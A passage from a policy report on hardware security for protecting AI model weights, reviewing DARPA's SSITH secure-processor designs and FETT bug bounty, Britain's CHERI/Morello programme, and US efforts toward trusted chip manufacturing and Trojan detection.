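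An attacker can sometimes work this out by probing the machine and watching its responses. Morpheus therefore changes its keys and rearranges critical pieces of code and data 20 times a second. According to DARPA (2020), the Michigan team estimated that whatever a hacker learns is useless 50 milliseconds later.

The extra bytes still land outside the buffer, though. Suppose a marker next to the buffer records whether the user is an administrator. An attacker does not need to know any address to change it. Morpheus's shuffling may make the marker harder to hit, but encrypting pointers does not protect it.

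#### HARD: a second set of circuits that watches

Lockheed Martin's Hardware Architecture Resilience by Design (HARD) leaves the main processor almost unchanged. Extra circuits alongside it monitor the instruction stream, use familiar patterns to identify what the program is doing, and flag signs of an attack. One such sign could be a function that returns somewhere other than where it was called. DARPA does not specify which patterns HARD looks for.

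HARD is the easiest of the four designs to adopt. Existing software runs unchanged, a chipmaker can add the circuits to any type of processor, and a buyer can choose how many to pay for. But HARD has to recognize an attack, whereas CHERI only has to check that an address is within its limits, so an attack that resembles normal behavior should have a better chance against HARD.

#### Sanctum: a sealed room for secrets

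The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Sanctum limits what the attacker gains from the overflow but does not prevent it. A program puts its secrets, and the code that uses them, in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. The attacker in the example takes over the server program, and perhaps then the whole operating system, but still cannot read the secrets in the enclave.

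A small piece of trusted firmware, the security monitor, creates the enclaves and keeps them apart. Sanctum divides the processor's cache, its fast temporary memory, and clears shared parts of the processor when switching between tasks. Without these steps, a hostile program could infer secrets by timing its own access to memory it shares with the enclave. Sanctum also supports attestation of the code an enclave started with.

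Sanctum is the closest of the four to confidential computing, which AI companies already use. Salmon criticized commercial enclaves from Arm and Intel for leaving about 90 percent of a processor's capability unprotected. The isolation also does not help when the flawed program is inside the enclave. A model server running there with the overflow in its own code could still leak the weights.

### The public hacking test

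From July to October 2020, DARPA let outsiders attack all four designs in its first bug bounty, a program that pays people for the flaws they find. DARPA called it Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT) and ran it with the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service and the security company Synack. Most participants came from Synack's pool of vetted hackers. More than 500 others entered a qualifying contest, and 24 of them earned a fast track into the pool.

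The teams had built their protections into RISC-V processors emulated on FPGAs, which participants reached through Amazon's cloud. Each processor ran a full software stack and a demonstration application with invented data, such as a voter registration database, a medical records server or a password manager. DARPA deliberately included programs that attackers could exploit on an ordinary processor. Participants could also write their own vulnerable programs and try to use them to disprove the processor's security claims.

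DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on more than 980 processors, which were copies of a handful of versions, and found 10 valid vulnerabilities. DARPA rated seven critical and three high on a standard scale. Most of the bug reports came from programs participants had written, so the protections held up well against the ready-made targets. According to the announcement, the teams had patched four of the flaws by the end of the contest, but DARPA's contest website lists three.

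Most of the critical flaws arose where the hardware, firmware and operating system meet. Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top of DARPA’s hardware bug bounty*, one participant's account, gives examples. The participant found four ways past Sanctum and two past CHERI, which together may make up more than half of the contest's total.

Sanctum's security monitor checked an enclave's digital signature before running it, but did not check that a thread (a running sequence of instructions) belonged to the enclave in which it ran. The participant created one properly signed enclave and a second with a thread that pointed to hostile code. The monitor then ran the second enclave's thread inside the first, and the thread copied out the decrypted contents. This closely resembles the composition attacks on accelerators that worry the SL5 Task Force.

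Another attack on Sanctum used the mailboxes through which enclaves exchange messages. The participant requested an enclave with about a quintillion mailboxes, so many that the monitor's calculation of the memory needed overflowed and produced a tiny number. Most of the mailboxes therefore lay outside the enclave, and a message to one of them overwrote memory elsewhere. Numeric errors are one of the seven classes SSITH was supposed to remove, and this one was in the firmware that provided the protection.

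The CHERI attacks exploited software that handles capabilities. One targeted the memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs. When a program requests a larger buffer, the allocator may extend the old one into unused space next to it. The allocator erased that space first but missed 64 bytes of its own records, which could contain a capability for a very large region of memory. The program could then use that capability to write over neighboring buffers. The other attack exploited operating system code that failed to check a buffer's limits before writing data into it.

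In the allocator attack, the processor enforced the limits it was given, but the limits were far too wide. A proof about the instruction set could not have caught this, because every instruction behaved as specified. The trusted computing base of a CHERI machine therefore includes the allocator and the core of the operating system, and both need the same scrutiny as the processor.

DARPA considered FETT a success, and Rebello said it had shown the designs to be "quite effective" against common attacks. That conclusion is reasonable for the programs DARPA supplied, but the total of 10 flaws is hard to interpret because the announcement gives no figure for unprotected processors attacked under the same rules. It also does not identify which designs had the flaws. A design with fewer reported flaws might only have been harder to study, since Sanctum and CHERI were both open source and the participant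 who broke them began by reading their code.

The effort was also small by SL5 standards. Thirteen thousand hours averages about 22 hours per participant. The 1,000 experts in the SL5 Task Force's threat model could do that much work in less than two days.

Participants also had no physical access to a real chip, so they could not probe its wires, measure its power use or radio emissions, or tamper with it before delivery. An FPGA imitation differs from a manufactured chip in timing and power use, so even a perfect score would have left those side channels untested.

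### What became of the final phase

In January 2021, DARPA expected the third phase to produce a manufactured chip and to extend the protections to Arm and x86, the instruction sets that most phones and servers use. Rebello told IEEE Spectrum that three teams had already moved their designs to Arm processors, in a fraction of the time the RISC-V versions had taken.

That June, DARPA released the FETT test platform, its evaluation tools and the basic RISC-V processors for anyone to use. The release did not include the protections (DARPA, 2021). Other researchers could use it to test secure processors, and Rebello hoped it would lead to a common benchmark for comparing them.

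DARPA chose HARD for the chip, a natural choice because Lockheed could attach it to Arm's processor without redesigning the processor. The Air Force Research Laboratory awarded Lockheed a $13.6 million contract on DARPA's behalf, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to develop ASIC hardware to counter cyber vulnerabilities* (2021). In October 2021, Lockheed expected to spend two years combining its monitoring circuits with a dual-core Arm processor, according to DARPA (2021). The contract was due to end on September 28, 2023, according to AFCEA's *Lockheed is Demonstrating Application Specific Integrated Circuit Technology*.

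It is unclear whether Lockheed finished the chip. DARPA's program page now marks SSITH as complete. It calls manufactured chips the program's "ultimate goal" but does not report that any were made. The page says companies have put SSITH technologies into commercial designs, but it does not name a company or product.

Salmon had foreseen that it would be difficult to get companies to adopt the technology. The 2017 presentation called it "critical" to convince companies that security was in their own interest, and named Intel, Texas Instruments and NXP among the firms DARPA wanted to take part. None of them was among the nine original contractors, which were universities, research organizations and Lockheed.

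SSITH avoided one mistake of the Orange Book era, which was making buyers choose a special machine to get protection. DARPA wanted design tools that would build protection into ordinary chips. But chipmakers still had to decide to use the tools, and DARPA had no large customer waiting for the result. CHERI went further than the other designs mainly because Britain gave it a second sponsor and a chip designer.

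### What this offers a data center that protects weights

The clearest use for SSITH's designs is in host processors, which NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin systems still depend on for protection. Buffer errors are common in the operating systems, networking code and drivers that hosts run. CHERI would make the host harder to take over, and isolation like Sanctum's would limit what an attacker could read after taking it over. A data center would still need a server processor with these features, and DARPA does not name one that the data center could buy.

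Accelerators are a bigger gap because they hold the decrypted weights while a model runs. SSITH's test processors were all general-purpose, and CHERI's checks in the host do not control what an accelerator does with its own memory. CHERI or HARD might protect the small control processors that run firmware inside accelerators, but a chipmaker would have to add that protection.

Better processors also don't solve the trusted-subject problem of the 1980s. A logic error could cause the software that runs a model to include pieces of the weights in its answers without accessing memory outside its limits, and CHERI would not stop this.

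DARPA excluded physical attacks from the start. Salmon's list of excluded topics included electromagnetic side channels and hardware Trojans, which other government programs covered, and the presentation also ruled out anti-tamper packaging. An attacker with a probe, or a supplier who altered the chip, could therefore bypass the protections.

Insiders could also bypass the four designs. None of them would stop an engineer with permission to copy the weights, because that access is valid. An administrator with authority to approve firmware could install a weakened version of Sanctum's security monitor, and the processor would accept it as genuine.

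## Britain's jointly funded attempt to bring secure processors to market

DARPA paid for much of the research behind CHERI but did not get a major chipmaker to put the design into a product. Britain tried to do that with Digital Security by Design (DSbD), a program that ran from 2019 to 2025 and shared its costs with industry. DSbD paid for Morello, a working server-class chip, and put hundreds of Morello boards into companies and universities. A few small firms now sell or develop CHERI processors, but Arm, which designed Morello, has not added CHERI to its commercial designs.

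### The deadlock and the money

Arm had worked with the CHERI researchers since 2014, according to SRI's *The new CHERI-enabled Morello boards*. In 2018, Arm's chief architect, Richard Grisenthwaite, and John Goodacre, who then worked at Arm and later directed DSbD, began pressing for a public program. According to their testimony to Parliament, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), they did so because chipmakers would not build a processor without software for it, and programmers would not write that software until the processor existed. Goodacre said that Arm, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all asked the government for help because no company had both the means and the motive to solve this problem alone.

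The government put in £70 million and expected at least £117 million from industry. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for the state research funder UK Research and Innovation, lists where most of the public money went.

| Purpose | Public money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Morello prototype | £37.5 million | Arm, with the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh |
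| Demonstrations in industry | £11.8 million | Six projects, the largest at The Hut Group, an online retailer |
| Academic research | £9.6 million | Nine projects |
| Software for CHERI | £8.2 million | 20 projects |
| Social science on adoption | £3.6 million | A research hub at four universities |
| Company access to boards | £1.8 million | Digital Catapult, which ran the scheme |

About half of the money went into one chip. DARPA's SSITH program had a budget of similar size, but nine contractors shared it.

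UKRI gives final totals of £83.5 million in public money and £270 million from industry. The industry figure overstates what companies put into the funded projects. When RSM counted £238 million in 2025, nearly £132 million of it was "aligned" investment, meaning research that companies such as Google and Microsoft did outside those projects. Without it, the industry total would be about £106 million, slightly below the original target. The aligned money shows that large companies took CHERI seriously, but they may have spent some of it even without the programme.

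### Morello and its users

Arm built Morello by adding CHERI to the Neoverse N1, an existing server processor, and shipped the first boards in January 2022. Digital Catapult then took six groups of companies through a Technology Access Programme, which gave them technical support and boards to try their own software on. Universities and government laboratories, including some in the United States and Australia, also received boards.

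This increased the number of people who could work with CHERI, by Goodacre's estimate from half a dozen scientists to about 500 engineers. DSbD was less successful at persuading companies to plan products. It missed its target of 200 companies judging the board favorably for future use, although 80 percent of respondents to a program survey were favorable. Funding for nearly all the projects ended by March 2025, and UKRI plans no further activity.

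### Why Arm did not take the next step

The business case for DSbD assumed that Arm would add CHERI to one of its standard designs and that the major phone operating systems would then adopt it. By 2025, UKRI considered this "not likely in the medium term". Adapting the phone software would cost too much unless a major supplier of phones or operating systems demanded it, and none had.

Grisenthwaite had explained Arm's position to the committee a year earlier. Designing a modern processor costs tens to hundreds of millions of pounds, and CHERI's extra transistors make each chip more expensive. Yet hardly anyone buys a new phone because the old one is not secure enough. In the 1980s, Honeywell's marketing staff had reached a similar conclusion about an A1 rating.

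Goodacre told the committee that DSbD had broken the deadlock between hardware and software, but that a second market failure remained because suppliers could not expect a return on adopting CHERI. A legal requirement alone would not have solved this because, as Goodacre pointed out, power companies ordered to use CHERI would have had nothing to buy.

In September 2022, Microsoft announced a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside devices such as meters and industrial controls. It used the open RISC-V instruction set, so it did not depend on Arm. In response, DSbD paid lowRISC, a developer of open chip designs, to make test boards for it. The last group in the access program used these boards instead of Morello.

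### Who would have to move first

*CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), examined who might adopt CHERI. The researchers combined market statistics with interviews and a survey, and compiled a database of 394 firms in Britain that could use the technology. They concluded that adoption depends above all on chip designers and systems manufacturers, the companies that build chips into finished equipment. Software companies also have to adapt their code. The people who knew about CHERI were mostly engineers and security specialists, while the senior executives who would have to approve the spending knew less. DSIT therefore judged many of the main barriers to be economic rather than technical.

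The barriers to adopting CHERI vary by industry. In phones, CHERI competes for chip space with features that customers notice, and a huge amount of existing software would need updating. Telecom companies keep expensive equipment for years and want to see a return before replacing it, though CHERI could cut their maintenance costs. Carmakers have long supply chains and many standards to satisfy. DSIT expected embedded devices to come first because their processors are simpler and some have little existing software to carry over. In defense, the government could use its purchasing power, and DSIT advised recommending or requiring memory safety in public procurement.

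The five markets that DSIT examined in detail did not include data centers. An AI company would probably find the software problem easier than a phone maker would, because it controls much of what runs on its servers and does not depend on thousands of outside app developers. It would still need CHERI versions of its operating system and accelerator drivers, and the accelerator maker would have to supply the drivers.

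### The defense trial

*Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) describes engineers' attempts to move real software to Morello. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gave boards and up to 12 months of funding to 15 teams from companies and universities. Each team chose its own software, such as drone control components, a smart camera or a web server, and wrote a final report, and Faily sorted the reports' contents by theme. The laboratory decided against common numerical measures because the projects differed so much, so the trial shows which problems arose but not how much difficulty they would cause a typical user.

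The code needed surprisingly few changes. One team adapted a library of 216,650 lines by changing 39 lines and adding ten to set up its tools. Finding the lines to change sometimes took much longer than changing them. Some programs relied on pointers being 64 bits long on a 64-bit machine, but CHERI's are twice that length. This caused problems even for a common build tool, which checked the length of a pointer to identify the type of machine it was running on.

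Most of the other trouble came from the surrounding software. Teams ran into missing packages, unstable drivers, weak debuggers and outdated documentation, and many had to cut back their plans. They found it especially hard to divide programs into compartments. Performance was adequate for an experimental machine, but one networking framework at times lost 35 percent of its throughput. Teams also found that CHERI's tools caught memory errors better than other tools. One team thought code would be worth testing on Morello even if the final product used an ordinary chip.

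The trial produced little evidence of how well CHERI resists attack, because the teams mainly checked that their software still worked. Faily found that by default CHERI prevents only two of the ten entries on a standard list of dangerous software weaknesses, although supporters often say it could address about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities. The two it prevents do not include use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already given up. Faily also warns that CHERI stops an attack by raising an error, which could crash the program. A crash could be dangerous in a vehicle or aircraft.

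Lindsay and Shaw replied in *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*, published on the website of the CHERI Alliance, an industry group. Both work for Codasip, a European processor designer that sells CHERI products. They point out that Morello was a research chip. Arm had little time and money, so it added CHERI to an existing processor without widening the data paths for the longer pointers. Codasip has since designed a processor around CHERI. The main CHERI operating system now also protects against use-after-free, and recent benchmarks show an average overhead of 3.8 percent.

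Lindsay and Shaw accept Faily's count of two weaknesses out of ten, with use-after-free as a possible third, but reply that attackers exploit these weaknesses most. This is fair, because a few kinds of error can account for a large share of attacks. Lindsay and Shaw also concede that the documentation needed work and that dividing a program into compartments requires substantial redesign. Their explanation for Morello's slowness is plausible, but they do not identify the benchmarks. Their claim that the 15 teams would have an easier time today is only a prediction. Repeating the trial on newer hardware would be more convincing.

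### Commercial uptake in 2026

When RSM finished its evaluation in July 2025, no CHERI product was on the market. RSM expected the first products around the end of that year, from companies including SCI Semiconductor, a British startup. In September 2026, SCI raised £5 million to scale up production of its ICENI chip (Today's Startup News, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M*, 2026). Two months later, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing its ICENI microcontrollers and processors.

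Codasip put itself up for sale in July 2025, and in April 2026 it announced that it would sell its low-end processor business and concentrate on CHERI. The American chipmaker Onsemi bought the business for a reported $14.5 million and took on 27 of about 260 employees, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026). Codasip's chief executive, Ron Black, says in the CHERI Alliance's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI* that demand has grown and that defense will be the first commercial market. Harold is more skeptical in *Codasip bets the company on secure compute*, calling CHERI a "niche bet" and interpreting the change of direction as a sign that Codasip had failed to sell the whole company on acceptable terms. Both could be right, since a small defense market might support a company that can no longer compete in low-end processors.

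No maker of data-center processors appears to have committed to CHERI. Codasip plans faster processors than the ones it sold, but Black's examples of customers come from defense and critical infrastructure. Arm has shown with Morello that it can add CHERI to a server processor, but Harold writes that Arm found no commercial argument for doing so in a product.

### Dover Microsystems, an American comparison

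CHERI's first funding came from a DARPA program called CRASH, which also supported Draper's work on a different kind of secure processor. Draper's design adds a second circuit that checks each instruction against security rules before the main processor can do damage. Draper created a company, Dover Microsystems, in 2017 to bring the design to market. Under their agreement, Draper kept the government and military customers and Dover took the commercial ones, according to PRWeb (2017). Dover raised $6 million from investors that included Draper and the venture arm of the chipmaker Qualcomm, citybizlist reported.

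NXP (2018), one of the chipmakers DARPA had hoped to interest in SSITH, announced that it would use Dover's CoreGuard technology in future products. But *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor* (Turner, 2026), a profile of Dover, mentioned no other commercial customer. The founder's biography, Manning's *Jonathan Rosenberg*, says that the pandemic led him to turn Dover into a Defense Department business. Dover survived in the defense market, which Draper had originally kept for itself, and Rosenberg later handed the chief executive job to someone from a major defense contractor.

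The British companies also rely partly on government money. SCI says it has £7.7 million in government contracts, more than it raised from investors in September.

### What the matching funds could and could not buy

Matching funds suited the deadlock between hardware and software because they paid for a chip that Arm had little commercial reason to make and got programmers working on it before there was a product. RSM could not measure how much would have happened without DSbD, because it had no comparison group and 21 of its 25 final interviews were with people whose projects had received money. But Morello itself almost certainly depended on the program, given what Grisenthwaite said about cost and demand.

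Industry's matching funds did not create customers. DSbD counted research spending toward the match, so industry could double its target without anyone ordering a chip. The organizers had originally requested more money so they could work on adoption, but they received less and gave priority to proving the technology. In 2024, Goodacre suggested that around £100 million more would be useful. Part of it would let the government order a complete system for one use, such as secure energy meters, before the product existed, and the rest would extend the approach to other markets. The government order would have given chipmakers a committed buyer, as Blacker's developers had in the 1980s, but DSbD closed without one.

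## Programs to make chips that can be trusted

CHERI and the SSITH processors protect a computer only if the factory builds the design it receives and nobody alters or swaps the chip afterwards. DARPA left that problem to other programs. Since 2004, the US government has paid for factories with security-cleared staff, a way to split a chip's manufacture between two factories, and tools for inspecting finished chips. More recently, it has tried to check chips using data that factories record during production.

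### Where an adversary could interfere

A chip company designs a chip with software from specialist suppliers and usually includes circuit blocks licensed from other firms. A mask maker turns the design into masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print each layer of the chip. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, builds transistors on a silicon wafer and then adds layers of metal wiring on top. Another plant cuts the wafer into pieces called dies and seals them in packages. The maker then tests the chips, loads keys and firmware, and ships them.

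An adversary with access to this chain could insert a hardware Trojan, copy the design or substitute a different part. A Trojan is the most direct threat to AI weights, because it could disable an accelerator's memory isolation. A copied design would help an attacker look for flaws, though it does not contain the weights.

In 2022, a congressional committee ordered an independent review of how the Defense Department handles these risks. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reported the consensus of 27 experts from government, industry and universities. The third column below gives the panel's ratings for custom military chips.

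| Stage | Possible interference | Risk of tampering | Public programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Trojan in a licensed block or added by design software; stolen files | High | Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon; quantifiable assurance |
| Design verification | Tests that overlook a Trojan | Medium to high | Quantifiable assurance |
| Masks | Altered or copied patterns | Medium to low | Trusted Foundry |
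| Wafer fabrication | Altered circuits; extra chips made for resale | Medium to low | Trusted Foundry; Trusted Integrated Chips; quantifiable assurance; TRUST and RAVEN, which inspect the result |
| Packaging | Extra or substituted die | High | Trusted Foundry's accredited packaging firms |
| Testing and configuration | Hostile firmware; stolen keys | High | Trusted Foundry's accredited test firms |
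| Delivery | Counterfeit or altered part | Not rated | SHIELD |

The panel gave masks and wafers the lowest ratings because an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a modern factory's output undetected. It criticized the government for concentrating on those two stages anyway. The ratings are expert judgments, not counts of known attacks, and they depend heavily on the foundry's own monitoring. They would be much less reassuring if the foundry's managers or its host government took part in the attack.

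### Trusted Foundry

The NSA used to make sensitive chips in its own factory at Fort Meade, Maryland. In a February 2005 budget document, the Pentagon estimated that updating the factory would cost $1.7 billion, which the NSA could not afford. The Pentagon and the NSA had already started the Trusted Foundry program with IBM in 2004. Under their "take or pay" contract, the government paid for capacity whether or not it used it.

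The program adds security to a commercial factory's normal work. The government clears the site and the people who will handle its orders. At IBM's plants in Vermont and New York, it also paid for secure communications equipment and changes to the buildings. A government office collects small orders from many military programs, and these orders can share a wafer to save money. Cleared staff then control access to the designs, masks and wafers. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, which now runs the program, also accredits firms for design, packaging and testing, according to its *Trusted Supplier Program*.

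This was cheap compared with owning a factory. The Pentagon budgeted $30 million for 2005 and a little over $40 million a year for the end of the decade, and expected the NSA to contribute equal amounts. At that combined rate, the program would have taken about 20 years to spend as much as the Fort Meade upgrade cost. Later budget documents record $39.5 million for 2009 and $69 million for 2017.

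The arrangement did not keep the government at the leading edge of chip manufacturing. Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometers, though the number is now more a label than a measurement. Smaller numbers mean newer generations.

- In 2009 the program concentrated on 65 and 45 nanometers, close to the best then on sale.
- In 2017 it could reach only 32 nanometers, as Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported. The first 32-nanometer processors had gone on sale seven years earlier.
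- In March 2023 it accredited a 12-nanometer process. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC, the world's largest, was already producing 3-nanometer chips.

The program fell behind partly because it depended on one supplier. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) reported to Congress the findings of its audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). By August 2014 the Defense Department had accredited 64 suppliers, but only IBM offered the advanced technology the department needed, and military programs hardly used the others. The department's strategy covered tampering and leaks but not the loss of IBM as a supplier, and GAO found no near-term alternative.

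By the time of Mak's testimony, IBM had handed its factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor belonged to the government of Abu Dhabi. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing chip generations below 12 nanometers, according to Blessing's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). When Coleman's panel reported, the department had no plan to accredit anything newer.

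The program also provides weaker evidence of chip integrity than its name suggests. The Defense Microelectronics Activity promises that trusted sources will prevent tampering, but Coleman's panel found that the program mainly protects secrets and assumes, without checking, that the factory's normal practices keep Trojans out. Staff security clearances may make sabotage less likely, but they don't establish that a particular chip matches its design.

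Most defense chips don't go through the program. Department rules require an accredited supplier for chips designed or made specifically for military use, but most of the chips the department buys are ordinary commercial products. An NVIDIA AI accelerator would count as a commercial product.

### Dividing a chip between two factories

IARPA announced the Trusted Integrated Chips program in 2011 to get advanced chips from foundries that the government did not trust. Most leading foundries were then abroad or foreign-owned. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013) reports that the existing trusted foundries could not supply everything the government needed.

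The program's method, split manufacturing, relies on the fact that only a chip's transistors and lowest wires need the most advanced equipment. The upper wires are wider, so an older factory can make them.

1. The designer divides the masks into two sets.
2. An advanced but untrusted foundry builds the transistors and perhaps the lowest wiring layers.
3. The wafers go to a secure American factory, which adds the remaining wires.

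The first foundry sees the transistors but not all the connections between them, so in principle it can't work out what the circuit does or which transistors a Trojan should attack. One slide in IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011) assigns 15 to 25 masks to the untrusted foundry and one to eight to the trusted factory.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built working test chips this way in 2014. According to their abstract, which SemiWiki reproduces, they split production after the first metal layer, with negligible effect on speed or area. The chips used 130-nanometer technology, which was more than a decade old by then. The researchers showed that two factories can complete one chip, but not that the method works for the most advanced generations, where it would be most useful.

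A year earlier, Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri had published an attack in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*. Design software places connected parts close together to keep the wires short. An attacker at the first foundry can therefore guess that an unfinished wire connects to a suitable part nearby. The attack recovered 96 percent of the hidden connections on standard test circuits.

The danger depends on what the attacker wants to do. In a design with a million hidden connections, a 96 percent success rate would leave 40,000 mistakes, so a copied chip would not work. But an attacker inserting a Trojan needs to correctly understand only the small area it targets. Accelerators may be especially easy to decipher because they repeat the same arithmetic unit thousands of times, so an attacker has to work it out only once.

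Designers can respond by misleading the attacker about which parts belong together. They can also split the chip at a lower layer, as the Carnegie Mellon team did, which hides more connections. But the trusted factory must then print finer wires, so it needs equipment closer to the state of the art, which reduces the method's main advantage.

Other techniques hide the design without a second factory. In logic locking, the designer adds circuits that work properly only after someone loads a secret key into the finished chip. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) lists logic locking as a defense against an untrusted foundry. Camouflaging, which makes different circuits look alike under a microscope, does not work against a foundry because the foundry has to know what it is building.

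### Inspecting the finished chip

DARPA's TRUST program, which began in 2007, looked for Trojans in chips from untrusted sources. DARPA's *TRUST* explains that the researchers treated any difference from the intended chip as suspicious, so they did not have to predict what a Trojan would look like. DARPA measured each method by how often it caught altered chips and how often it raised false alarms. In each of three one-year phases, the teams had to examine more transistors in less time with fewer mistakes. DARPA's account does not include results.

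False alarms are a serious problem when altered chips are rare. Suppose a test catches 99 percent of altered chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. If 10 of 100,000 accelerators contain a Trojan, the test will flag about 10 altered chips and 1,000 good ones. The buyer then needs a slower, more certain method to tell them apart.

IARPA's RAVEN program worked on imaging every layer of a chip and comparing it with the design. Its target was a square centimeter of a 10-nanometer chip in 25 days. In 2019, with IARPA support, Holler and colleagues used a Swiss X-ray source the size of a large building to image parts of a 16-nanometer chip. They resolved details of about 19 nanometers and compared the images with the mask files. This was an advance, but it covered only a tiny part of a large processor.

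Even at RAVEN's target speed, imaging one of the largest accelerator dies (about 8 square centimeters) would take 200 days, and a Blackwell accelerator has two such dies. Buyers could therefore image only a few samples, and they would also need design files that chipmakers guard closely.

Sampling works well against a Trojan in a mask, because the Trojan appears on every chip the factory prints with that mask and one good image could reveal it. The attacker also risks discovery by any other customer who inspects the same product. But if someone swaps one chip in a thousand after manufacture, a buyer would have to examine about 3,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding a swapped one.

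DARPA's SHIELD program, announced in 2014, addressed chip substitution by trying to make each chip identifiable. It aimed to produce a die a tenth of a millimeter across, costing less than a cent, that a manufacturer could put inside a chip's package. The die would hold an encrypted identity and sensors that record tampering, and a handheld probe would power and read it. There is little public evidence that chipmakers adopted it. SHIELD could show that a package was the one the maker shipped, but not that the maker's chip was free of Trojans. The identity keys in today's accelerators already do part of what SHIELD was designed to do.

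Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, another DARPA program, focused on chip design. In 2020 DARPA chose teams led by Synopsys, a major supplier of chip-design software, and the defense contractor Northrop Grumman to build tools that automatically add protection against side channels, Trojans, copying and counterfeiting. The designer would choose how much speed, power and chip area to give up for that protection. Chip companies already buy Synopsys's software, so the tools had a better route to the market than a special processor would have had. But DARPA has published little about how well the resulting chips resist attack, so the program's main contribution may be more convenient tools rather than proven security.

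### From trusted people to evidence about the chip

The Defense Department learned the limits of trusted factories from a military GPS project. The project's new receiver chip needed technology that no accredited supplier had, and officials refused to exempt it from the rule requiring one. The project's engineers won approval for a set of protections at a commercial foundry. They also kept military-specific features out of the design they gave the foundry and planned to load them after manufacture. Getting access took more than two years, according to Coleman.

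The department began extending this approach to other chips in July 2020 under the name "quantifiable assurance". Modern factories record every step of production to find defects, and the same records can contain signs of tampering. For example, an unexplained delay might mean someone had time to alter a batch, and a wafer count that doesn't match the order might mean the foundry made extra chips. At the design stage, reviewers check licensed circuit blocks and compare the finished layout with what the designer specified.

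The argument for the change is mainly economic. The department buys too few chips to support its own advanced factory, and leading chipmakers do not need its business. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) notes that some avoid it. Checking data that a factory already collects burdens a chipmaker much less than requiring security clearances for its staff, and it also produces evidence about the chips.

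Between 2021 and 2023, a pilot project tried the method on three military designs, two made at Intel and one at GlobalFoundries. Both foundries supplied the data the department requested, and nearly all of it already existed. The reviewers found inconsistencies and some vulnerabilities that the designers had missed. But the companies formatted their data differently, and owners of licensed circuits and design software restricted who could see it. The pilot also left out packaging, which the panel had rated a high risk.

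The harder objections concern what the evidence can show. Coleman's panel rejected the word "quantifiable" because nobody can measure assurance as a number. Foundries also produce the data that reviewers use to judge them, so a dishonest foundry could falsify it. Independent tests of the finished chips would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The department also had trouble organizing the work. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that officials had missed a January 2021 deadline for new security standards. The NSA had declined to help lead the effort because it could not expand its staff and facilities in time. The department also told the Inspector General that it could not plan a full transition until someone had proved the new method at least as protective as the old one. The congressional committee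 that ordered Coleman's review called this requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle. That concern was reasonable, because nobody had shown how well the trusted factories kept Trojans out either.

Coleman's panel recommended using both methods, with cleared staff to protect secrets and production data to check integrity. Current policy is similar. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) directs the department's branches to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. It also allows "evidence-based assurance" and other methods that a branch's head approves.

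The strength of the evidence should depend on the attacker. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of hardware assurance, based on the harm that would follow if a system failed or an enemy subverted it. It covers attacks ranging from those that need minimal investment to those that are "a nation scale directed priority", which closely resemble the attacks SL5 is meant to withstand. The pilot tested only the lowest level of assurance.

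The NSA also warns against protecting only the chips that look important. A simple power-control chip may handle no secrets, but subverting it could still be catastrophic. The agency therefore advises never giving a chip a lower level than any chip it has a trusted or unfiltered connection to. In an AI server rack, that advice would extend strict requirements from the accelerators to many of the network and control chips around them.

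In August 2026, the NSA published its first guidance for custom chips under this scheme. The guidance describes 18 categories of threat, from design requirements to licensed circuits, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists recommendations for reprogrammable chips at all three levels, but for custom chips only at the lowest. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, notes that the new guidance mainly covers packages with a single die. Leading accelerators combine several dies and stacks of memory in one package, so the guidance largely doesn't cover them.

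### Secure Enclave and production in the United States

The department is now paying for access to newer American factories. In September 2024, Intel (2024) announced an award of up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to expand trusted production of leading-edge chips for the government. The chips will use Intel's 18A process, according to *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave* (Tom's Hardware). The name suggests 1.8 nanometers, far ahead of the 12 nanometers available at GlobalFoundries.

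The money comes from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Fortune (2024) reported that government agencies had argued over which of them would be responsible for it. In August 2025, Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10 percent, paid for partly with the Secure Enclave award, and said it would still meet its obligations under the program. The government is therefore now both a customer and part owner of its most advanced domestic supplier.

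A related program, RAMP-C, prepared the design tools and let defense and commercial customers make test chips on 18A. Intel (2026) announced in July that RAMP-C was complete and described Secure Enclave as the next step toward production. Intel reported prototypes but no production volumes, so Secure Enclave's capacity and cost per chip remain unclear.

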